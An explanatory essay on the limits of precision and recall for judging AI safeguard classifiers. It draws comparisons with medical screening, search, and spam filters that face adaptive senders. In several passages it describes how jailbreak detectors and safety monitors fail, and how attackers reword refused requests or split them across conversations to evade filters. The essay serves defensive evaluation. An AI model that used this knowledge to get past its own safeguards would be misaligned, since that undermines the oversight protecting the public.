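# When precision and recall are a sound guide to AI safeguards, and when they mislead

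## What precision and recall measure, and what is inferred from them

Companies that offer large language models to the public place automatic filters around them to keep people from getting useful help with, say, a biological weapon. A safeguard classifier is a filter that reads a request, a reply or both, and decides whether to allow, block or redirect it. Developers often score a classifier with two percentages, the share of harmful cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it stops by mistake. This kind of scoring developed in medical testing, document search and recommendation, where the thing being tested does not change to avoid detection, but people who want dangerous help from a language model can change what they write. Whether a good score still means less harm depends on several assumptions, which are not stated alongside most published figures.

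### The classifier and its four outcomes

A typical system works in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a small probe uses very little computing to score the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). When the score passes a set level, a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model that needs more computing, scores the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, into a final one. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The probe can only escalate, so a false alarm uses extra computing time but does not by itself lead to a refusal.

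OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a developer's report on a model's safety tests, describes a similar filter for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat a reply belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. Other systems redirect queries instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models when the safeguards flag them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same arrangement for the earlier Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute.

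Each case is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. A harmful case is a true positive, or catch, if the classifier flags it, and a false negative, or miss, if it doesn't. A harmless case is a false positive, or false alarm, if the classifier flags it, and a true negative if it doesn't.

The standard measures are ratios of these counts, and it matters which count sits at the bottom:

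- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. One minus this rate is specificity.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are harmful.

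Developers also publish flag rates, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, because they can count flags without knowing which cases were harmful. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session may hold many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with a rate per request.

The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a case. Lowering it catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. A recall figure carries almost no information without a false positive rate, because a classifier can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives an example of how much the choice of threshold matters. Letting a model reason before it classified generally improved accuracy. But at a threshold that held false positives to 1%, a fine-tuned safety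 classifier caught 40.0% of harmful cases when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first.

Developers usually fix one error rate and accept the resulting value of the other. In their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI instead fixed recall for its biology filter, requiring at least 95% for biology-related content and accepting a precision of about 74%. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

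### A worked example

Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000. Suppose also that a classifier that screens them has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is close to the share of all traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in its trial.

Of the 100 harmful exchanges, the classifier catches 95 and misses 5. Of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, it flags 0.05%, or about 5,000. That makes about 5,095 flags, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%. Someone who reviewed every flag would find about 53 false alarms for each real case.

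This classifier catches nearly everything harmful, but almost all of its flags are wrong. How much this low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the only consequence is a refused answer, one harmless exchange in 2,000 is affected. If a flag leads to a closed account or a call to the police, about 98% of the exchanges that trigger those actions are harmless.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

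precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Keeping the same classifier and the same 10 million exchanges, and changing only the base rate, gives the following.

| Base rate | Harmful cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 95% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5,000 | 95% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,995 | 95% | 66% |
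| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 95% | 95% |

Precision rises from 1.9% to 95%, and the number of misses from 5 to 5,000, although the classifier and its recall have not changed. Medical tests behave in the same way. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of diagnostic devices, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its precision is 82% where half the population has the condition, and 19% where one person in twenty has it. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws its lessons from tuberculosis testing, explains that prevalence determines how many cases any test misses, whatever its sensitivity.

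This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, while raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. When harmful events are this rare, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate and only slightly on recall. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all.

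A precision figure therefore depends on the mix of cases used to measure it. OpenAI tested the reasoning model in its ChatGPT agent filter on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The model's recall was 84% and its precision was 65%. Its precision would be different in ordinary traffic, which contains a different proportion of harmful cases.

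Recall is calculated from harmful cases alone, so it may vary less than precision when the share of harmful cases changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, though it notes that both can vary with features of a study or its population. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a statistical paper on diagnostic tests, says the two measures are independent of prevalence only if disease status alone affects the test result. For a safeguard classifier, the equivalent assumption is that nothing about a harmful request affects its score except its harmfulness. Wording and language can also affect the score, so a recall of 95% is an average over the particular collection of harmful requests tested.

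### From recall to harm

The inference to examine is that if recall is 95%, harm falls by 95%. Developers seldom write this out. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, reports that the company's first such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and restates this as having "blocked 95% of attacks". The arithmetic is right, since 4.4 is about 5% of 86, but the figure covers only the attacks that Anthropic measured. Concluding that 95% of the danger has gone takes a further step, which a formula makes explicit.

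Let N be the number of cases, b the base rate, r the recall and L the average loss from a miss. Then:

expected harm = N × b × (1 − r) × L

N × b is the number of harmful cases, and multiplying by 1 − r leaves the ones that get through. Without a classifier r is zero, and expected harm is N × b × L. Using a subscript 0 for the world without the classifier and 1 for the world with it, the proportion of harm that remains is:

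remaining harm = (1 − r) × (N₁ × b₁ × L₁) / (N₀ × b₀ × L₀)

With a recall of 95%, this equals 5% only if the fraction on the right equals one. That requires N, b and L to be the same with the classifier as without it, unless changes in them happen to cancel out. The recall must also stay at its tested value once people can react to the classifier.

The harm reduction inferred from recall is sensitive to its assumptions. In the example, if each of the 100 harmful exchanges causes one unit of loss, a classifier with 95% recall cuts the total from 100 to 5. If people who are refused send more requests and the number of harmful exchanges rises to 300, then 15 get through and harm falls by 85%. If recall in use is only 70%, 30 of the original 100 exchanges get through. If the five misses come from the most skilled users and each does four times the average damage, the loss is 20. The inference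 can also underestimate the benefit. If half of the would-be misusers give up once they learn that a filter exists, expected harm falls by 97.5% rather than 95%.

Five premises together license the step from a test score to a claim about harm:

1. Fixed population: the number and source of harmful cases do not depend on the classifier.
2. Transfer: the error rates that developers measure in testing hold in use.
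3. Separate errors: one miss does not make the next one likelier.
4. Settled labels: a stable rule decides, from the case itself, whether it is harmful.
5. Additive costs: total harm is the number of misses times an average loss.

The fixed-population assumption keeps N and b constant, and the transfer assumption allows the r measured in a test to stand in for the r in use. Both depend on the settled-labels assumption, because b and r can't be defined until someone can say which cases are harmful. The additive-costs assumption justifies using a single L.

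The formula does not show whether errors are independent. If a hundred harmful exchanges each independently have a 5% chance of slipping past the classifier, the expected number of misses is five. The expected number is also five if there is a 5% chance that one technique gets all hundred past it, but in that case a developer would usually see no misses and, one time in twenty, see a hundred. If one success teaches other people what works, the next attempt has a higher than 5% chance of succeeding.

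### Stationary and adversarial error

Several of these premises depend on whether people react to the classifier. Stationary error is error whose rate does not depend on anyone's response to it. For example, the classifier may block a student's chemistry question that resembles a dangerous one, or allow a harmful request in a language that was rare in the training data. Neither person is reacting to the classifier. A tester who collects enough such cases can estimate the error rate, with a margin of error, and expect roughly the same rate next month.

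Adversarial error is error that someone causes on purpose by adapting to the classifier. For example, a user might reword a refused request until it gets through. The resulting miss may look just like a stationary one in the developer's logs, but the rate of adversarial misses depends on how hard people try and what they have learned from earlier attempts, as well as on the classifier.

Drift is a broader term that covers any change over time in the cases that arrive. A new group of customers can cause drift without anyone trying to evade anything, and so can a news story that leads thousands of people to ask about the same virus.

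Saved collections of jailbreaks fall between stationary and adversarial error. Somebody wrote each prompt to beat a safeguard, often an older one, but a saved prompt cannot react to the classifier under test. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 saved exchanges to compare designs, and separately paid people to attack the working systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of the model itself, without its production classifiers. One evaluation uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In another, automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

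OpenAI had red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do, spend about a thousand hours looking for biological risks in its o3 and o4-mini models. They flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that a simulation of the company's blocking system missed four of these, for a recall of 98.7%. If the 309 were a random sample of harmful conversations, standard statistics would put the true miss rate between about 0.4% and 3.3%. That range accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for people who are blocked and then try something else. OpenAI states that the test does not simulate such attackers and that the company relies on additional human monitoring for them.

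## Medical screening and recommendation: where measured error rates can be relied on

Patients have no reason to try to defeat a cancer test, and tumours do not change in response to the threshold a laboratory chooses. Researchers can therefore measure a test's error rates in one group of people, apply them to a similar group, and forecast how many deaths a screening programme will prevent. Much the same reasoning applies to search engines and recommendation systems, mainly because most of their misses do very little harm. Error rates change in these fields too, sometimes a lot, but measuring them again can usually detect this.

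### Measuring errors in medicine

Public health has used sensitivity and specificity since at least Jacob Yerushalmy's *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947). Yerushalmy, a statistician, wanted to compare four kinds of chest X-ray for finding tuberculosis. About 1,200 people at a US Veterans' Administration institution had an X-ray of each kind, and five experts read all the films independently.

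The readers caused more error than the films did. From the same 1,256 full-size films, one expert picked out 56 possible cases and another 100. One expert's first reading missed 22% of the films that the same expert called positive a few months later. To correct for this, Yerushalmy counted a case as positive only if at least three of the five experts had called it positive on the full-size film. That left 61 cases, and each of the other three techniques missed 10% of them. Individual experts' readings had seemed to show that one technique was better than another, but the differences disappeared once the five opinions were pooled.

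England's bowel cancer screening programme, for example, currently plans with such figures. Every two years the National Health Service (NHS) posts a home kit to people aged 50 to 74. A laboratory measures traces of blood in the returned sample, and the programme invites anyone above a set level for more tests, which can include a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a camera). According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Wealth of evidence highlights the benefits of bowel cancer screening* (2025), 4,710,330 people took the test in the year to March 2024. The programme called back 83,112 of them, or 1.76%, and found 5,320 cancers. NHS England (2026) reports almost 5.2 million people screened in the following year, and about 100 cancers a week.

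In 2023–24, the test's precision for cancer was about 6.4%, or one cancer for every 16 people called back. Colonoscopies also found high-risk polyps, which can turn into cancer, 35,039 times, so many of the other call-backs were useful. The UK National Screening Committee puts false positives at 2 per 1,000 people screened. It must be counting quite minor findings as correct results, because the rate is about 17 per 1,000 if only cancer counts and at least 9 if high-risk polyps count as well.

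England is now lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports a forecast by University of Sheffield researchers that each year the change would produce 36% more positive results and find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps. On the 2023–24 figures, that would mean about 30,000 extra call-backs, or 45 for each extra cancer, which is nearly three times as many as for each cancer the programme already finds. The researchers also estimated that after 25 years at the lower threshold there would be 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year.

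Such a long forecast is possible because the amount of blood in a sample doesn't depend on where the laboratory sets its threshold. The forecast would be of little use if people with cancer wanted to keep their results just under 80 micrograms and knew how, as some athletes do with doping tests.

Screening changes the base rate, contrary to the fixed-population premise, but planners can predict the direction of the change. Removing polyps prevents some cancers. The committee cites a 2023 study in which bowel cancer became almost 7% less common among adults of screening age after the programme began.

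Doctors can also count missed cancers, because a cancer that screening overlooks often causes symptoms later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used these cancers to evaluate AI support in Swedish breast screening. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

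Interval cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. By those figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sensitivity rises if a programme finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, so the interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, is the safer guide to harm. Although some interval cancers start growing only after the scan, two years of follow-up still gave the researchers a usable count of misses in both groups. AI developers seldom get such follow-up when a classifier lets a dangerous answer through.

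### Search and recommendation

A search engine or a recommendation system produces a ranked list, so its precision and recall depend on how far down the list one looks. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items that appear among the first k. If a library holds 40 relevant articles and the first page of a search shows ten results, eight of them relevant, precision at 10 is 80% and recall at 10 is 20%. Recall at 10 could not exceed 25% in this case, because ten results can include at most ten of the 40 relevant articles.

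Few readers would complain that the page left out 32 articles. Someone who wants an introduction to the subject needs one good article, and any of the eight on the page will probably do. If a film service overlooks a film that a customer would have loved, it suggests another, and the customer loses only the difference in enjoyment between the two. The average loss from a miss, L in the formula for expected harm, is therefore close to zero.

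Some searches are exceptions because a single miss can matter. A patent examiner who overlooks one earlier invention may grant a patent that a court later throws out, and a lawyer may need every email about a contract. Safeguard classifiers are a harder case. A person looking for dangerous help, like the library reader, may need only one good answer, so a single miss can do serious harm to other people.

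Recall in search is also an estimate. To be sure that the library holds 40 relevant articles, someone would have to check the whole catalogue. Researchers who compare search engines on large collections often use pooling instead. They gather the top results from many engines, ask people to judge only those, and treat everything else as irrelevant. A relevant article that no engine ranked highly is therefore left out of the total, which makes every engine's recall look better than it is.

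Tests of recommendation systems have a similar gap. A tester hides some of a customer's past choices and checks how many of them the system recommends. A film the customer never came across then counts as a wrong suggestion, even if the customer would have loved it.

These estimates can still help a company choose between two systems, because much the same gaps affect both. They are a poor basis for estimating how many relevant items exist or how many a system missed. Website owners who write pages to climb the rankings pose a separate problem, closer to spam.

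### Error rates that move without an opponent

A test can perform well in a study and badly in a clinic even when nobody is trying to defeat it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, argued that this happens when a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which raised early hopes and then disappointed. They thought that studying a broader range of patients, and diagnosing them independently of the test result, might have prevented this.

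Researchers now call the problem the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that it arises because most diseases come in degrees and every test has some measurement error. People whose true condition lies near the cut-off are therefore the most likely to get a wrong result, and a test's error rates depend on how many such people take it. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than among the general public, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

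Suitable error rates depend on whom a study tests, as in a hypothetical example of two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first study takes its infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and its healthy ones from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The second tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one in ten patients at a family doctor's practice has a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. The share of infected patients the test misses changes even more, from 3% to 28%.

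The drop in specificity comes from which patients were chosen as the healthy group. People with a throat infection are easy to tell apart from people with a bad knee, but harder to tell apart from people with a viral cold, who are the ones who go to a family doctor to ask about antibiotics.

Shifts of this kind appear in large reviews of real tests. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy, comparing studies of the same test by how common the disease was among participants. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies where the disease was most common as in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. At those ratios, a sensitivity of 80% would rise to about 85% from the lowest-prevalence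 quarter to the highest, and a specificity of 90% would fall to about 81%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues report that an earlier review of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between test accuracy and prevalence in about one in three, with some changes reaching 40 percentage points. The common advice to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test is therefore only an approximation. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence may reflect severity rather than cause the changes itself, since a specialist clinic sees both more patients with the disease and sicker ones. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they drew on discussed spectrum effects.

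Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test in the population where doctors will use it. This works because the patients' condition does not depend on the evaluation. With 100 confirmed cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If a clinic starts to see milder cases, its doctors can check another 100 and get an equally good figure. If people were changing their behaviour to escape the test, the new figure could be out of date as soon as they learned what the test now caught.

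### Correcting a count for known errors

Known error rates also let a researcher estimate the number of true cases from the number of flags. Yerushalmy had pointed out that a health survey may need only a total, in which false negatives and false positives partly cancel out. The Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, removes the remaining error.

Let q be the share of all cases that a test flags. As before, b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Flags come from harmful cases that the test catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

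q = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Collecting the terms in b gives q − f = b × (r − f), and therefore b = (q − f) / (r − f). In medical terms, this becomes:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of cases, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate of harmful cases is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, and the classifier misses about 110 harmful cases per 100,000 cases screened.

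Suppose that sensitivity has fallen to 0.3 without anyone noticing, while the classifier still flags 2% of cases. The true rate of harmful cases is then 0.01 / 0.29, or about 3.4%. The developer's dashboard would look the same, but about 2,400 harmful cases would get through in every 100,000 cases, more than 20 times as many as the developer believed. The flag count can't reveal this, so someone has to measure sensitivity again on cases that resemble the current ones.

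An error in specificity matters just as much when true cases are rare. If specificity in the first example were 0.98 instead of 0.99, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimated true rate would be zero.

The same correction suits AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a judge marks 12% of answers as harmful, and human labels show that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. The human labels are essential because a judge's errors can be large. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked by hand 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harm that someone could act on. They therefore treated their detection figures as shares of attack prompts caught and made no claim about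 harm prevented.

The correction fixes only the total and can't identify which flagged cases are false alarms. It helps a developer estimate how common misuse is, but not decide whether to close a particular account.

### False positives among ordinary users

For AI safeguards, the medical approach works best on harmless requests, because most people who use a chatbot for homework or office work don't know or care what the safeguards' thresholds are. Some will reword a question after a refusal, but by then the false positive is already in the developer's logs.

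When harmful requests are rare, a developer can estimate the false positive rate without knowing recall. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the classifier flagged 0.05095% of all traffic and its false positive rate was 0.05%. The two figures would have been almost identical even if it had caught none of the harmful exchanges. So the flag rate on live traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues recorded in their month-long trial, is a close estimate of the false positive rate as long as misuse is rare. Recall is much harder to measure on live traffic, because at the same base rate reviewers would have to read about 10 million randomly chosen exchanges to find 100 harmful ones.

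Error rates measured on test collections are less dependable. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested it on prompts from real users, including those in the ToxicChat and WildChat collections. On ToxicChat, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. On WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have raised a rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher than that.

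Like the orthopaedic patients in the infection test example, Dolly's prompts are unusually easy to tell apart from the cases the detector is meant to catch. MTK scored them lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that suited Dolly was too low for ordinary traffic.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts mostly solved this, bringing MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall. Across twelve families of published jailbreaks, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues limited false positives to 1%, none of the detectors that read internal activations averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model.

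A small error in the false positive rate can hide a very large one in recall. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. No attacker in these tests adapted to the detectors, since all the attacks came from existing collections or reused their material. Better measurement can therefore expose the low recall, but determined attackers would be an additional problem.

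False positive rates also vary from one test collection to another. *Reasoning's Razor* reports results for a safety classifier that reasoned before it answered. At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 15.3% of harmless cases across nine collections, but the rate was 6.7% on ToxicChat and 44.1% on HarmBench, a collection for testing how models handle harmful requests.

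Many researchers don't report a false positive rate at the threshold that a defence would actually use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents, which attackers write so that a language model will retrieve them and repeat false information. Twelve of the evaluations left this rate out. The survey covers one narrow kind of filter, so the share may differ for safeguard classifiers in general.

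### Detecting users in distress

Of the tasks AI developers give classifiers, detecting users in a mental health crisis is probably the closest to medical screening. Most people in distress are not trying to get past a filter, and their condition exists whether or not the filter detects it. A false alarm also does relatively little harm if it only leads to a gentler reply or a helpline number.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how common such signs are among ChatGPT's users.

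| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the figure for users covers only explicit ones. The estimates amount to 700 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent for every million weekly users.

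OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly change the reported numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour change. It also compares detecting these events to testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

By the Rogan-Gladen formula, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.07% would flag about 0.07% of users even if none of them had psychosis or mania. To tell a real rate of 0.07% from zero, OpenAI would have to know its detector's specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The post gives neither the detector's recall nor its false positive rate, so outsiders can't correct the estimates, which are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

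OpenAI also tested how well its models reply to people in distress, as distinct from how well it detects them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader judged 92% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, against 27% for the previous version. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by 89% on the test, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in recent real traffic. OpenAI had picked the test conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it cautions that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so the human standard is uncertain too, as it was for Yerushalmy's X-ray readers.

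The measured rate also depends on whether the classifier is applied to a message, a conversation or a person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying when read with something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. A classifier could therefore score well on single messages and still miss many of the people at risk. To address this, OpenAI had a model write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance in giving safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

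Some of these users do have a reason to hide what they want. A person who wants instructions for self-harm or plans to hurt someone else may disguise the request to avoid a refusal. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where people with harmful aims would have more reason to split a request across separate conversations, or across accounts that no shared note would connect.

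## Spam filtering: errors that the sender produces on purpose

Spammers make money by getting past filters, and they can rewrite a message for almost nothing. Spam is therefore a direct test of the transfer premise, the assumption that the error rates developers measure in testing hold in use. The premise fails badly in experiments. Most people's inboxes are still usable, so a filter can be worth having even when its test score is a poor guide to its error rate in use.

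### Spam in a working mailbox

In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), Tom Fawcett objected that researchers commonly treated spam as a fixed collection of texts to sort. In a working mailbox, the mix of mail changes from day to day, and senders react to the filter.

Kristian Eide, testing filters on a personal mailbox, recorded daily spam shares between 32% and 90% within a single month. Some errors are also worse than others, and Fawcett's calculations assume that losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as seeing an unwanted one. Which of two filters is better can depend on both the share of spam and how bad each error is.

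Suppose filter A catches 95% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and filter B catches 80% of spam and blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail. Suppose also that each missed spam message does one unit of harm and each blocked legitimate message does ten. If 32% of 1,000 messages are spam, A does about 84 units of harm and B about 71, but if 90% are spam, A does 55 and B does 181.

Precision and recall don't account for how much harm each error does. Fawcett complained that some researchers had taken the two measures from information retrieval, the study of search, without asking whether they suited a filter. A false positive in a search is an irrelevant result that the reader skips, but in a spam filter it is a legitimate email that the reader may never see. Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail, argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats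 the purpose of a filter, because people then have to check their spam folders. Spammers also disguise their messages to get past the filter, while few authors disguise their articles to keep readers from finding them in a search.

Some changes in spam are drift, which would happen even if nobody used a filter. In April 2003, a flood of messages advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and most of the words that had identified it stopped being useful. Senders made other changes in response to filters. When filters began to look for particular words, senders broke those words up with stray punctuation. Filter designers then stripped out the punctuation and counted it as evidence of spam, and senders began padding their messages with ordinary words. Fawcett expected that senders would eventually find a way around any new filter.

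### The game between filter and sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game with two players. The filter moves first, by learning from labelled mail that no sender has tampered with. The sender then alters spam to get it past the filter, but can't alter anyone else's mail. Finally, the filter adjusts to the sender's changes.

Their filter uses naive Bayes, a method that adds up evidence word by word. A word that is commoner in spam than in legitimate mail raises a message's score, and a word that is commoner in legitimate mail lowers it. The filter blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold, which depends on its payoffs. It gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocks, depending on the experiment. If p is the probability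 that a message is spam and the larger penalty is 10, blocking is the better choice when:

p − 10 × (1 − p) > −p + (1 − p)

This works out to p > 11/13, or about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the filter should block a message only if it is at least 99.8% likely to be spam.

The sender gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that the filter blocks. Every change to a message has a cost, which may be the work of making it or the sales lost because the text is less persuasive. A message that already passes needs no changes. For one that the filter would block, let the gap be the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. The sender looks for the set of changes that does the following:

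minimise the total cost of the changes, provided that together they lower the score by at least the gap

Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage. The sender uses it only if it costs less than the 20 units they would earn by getting the message through.

Suppose each added word costs the sender one unit and lowers the score by 0.5, and a message that gets through earns 20 units. A message with a gap of 6 needs 12 extra words, so the sender adds them and gains 8 units overall. A message with a gap of 12 needs 24 words, which would cost more than the message would earn, so the sender leaves it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

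A filter's designer can therefore make evasion unprofitable by widening the gap, making changes more expensive, or reducing what a delivered message earns. An ordinary recall test measures none of these. It records only whether the filter catches each message as originally written, so a message that would get through with one extra word counts the same as one that would cost the sender too much to disguise.

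In the last move, the filter accounts for how the sender would disguise spam. When a message looks legitimate, the filter estimates how likely it is to be spam that the sender disguised with the easiest changes worth making. If that is likely enough, the filter blocks the message.

### Why methods for drift are not enough

Many learning methods assume that the data a classifier learns from and the data it later classifies come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. Engineers have long known that it is often false, and have built methods that adapt to gradual change, for example by giving more weight to recent cases.

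Dalvi and colleagues argue that these methods let the data change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". A filter retrained on last week's spam learns the disguises that beat last week's filter, and the sender then finds the easiest disguise that beats the new one. In a repeated version of the game, the filter stopped treating the words that senders were adding as signs of legitimate mail, then began to do so again once senders stopped using them. Its performance swung between two levels without reaching an equilibrium.

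The main experiments used mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table gives the results for a penalty of 10, first for the ordinary filter and then for one that accounted for the sender's reasoning.

| What the sender may do | Missed by ordinary filter | Recall | Missed by adjusted filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 80% | – | – |
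| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 0% | 93 | 81% |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 1% | 94 | 80% |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 15% | 164 | 66% |

The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages in every case. Someone who monitored only its false positives would have seen no change while recall fell from 80% to zero.

Ordinary changes in the mail did far less damage. Dalvi and colleagues also trained filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a quite different collection of 1,431 emails about conferences, jobs and products for sale. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. A filter can work well on mail from a new source and still fail completely against a sender who studies how the filter works.

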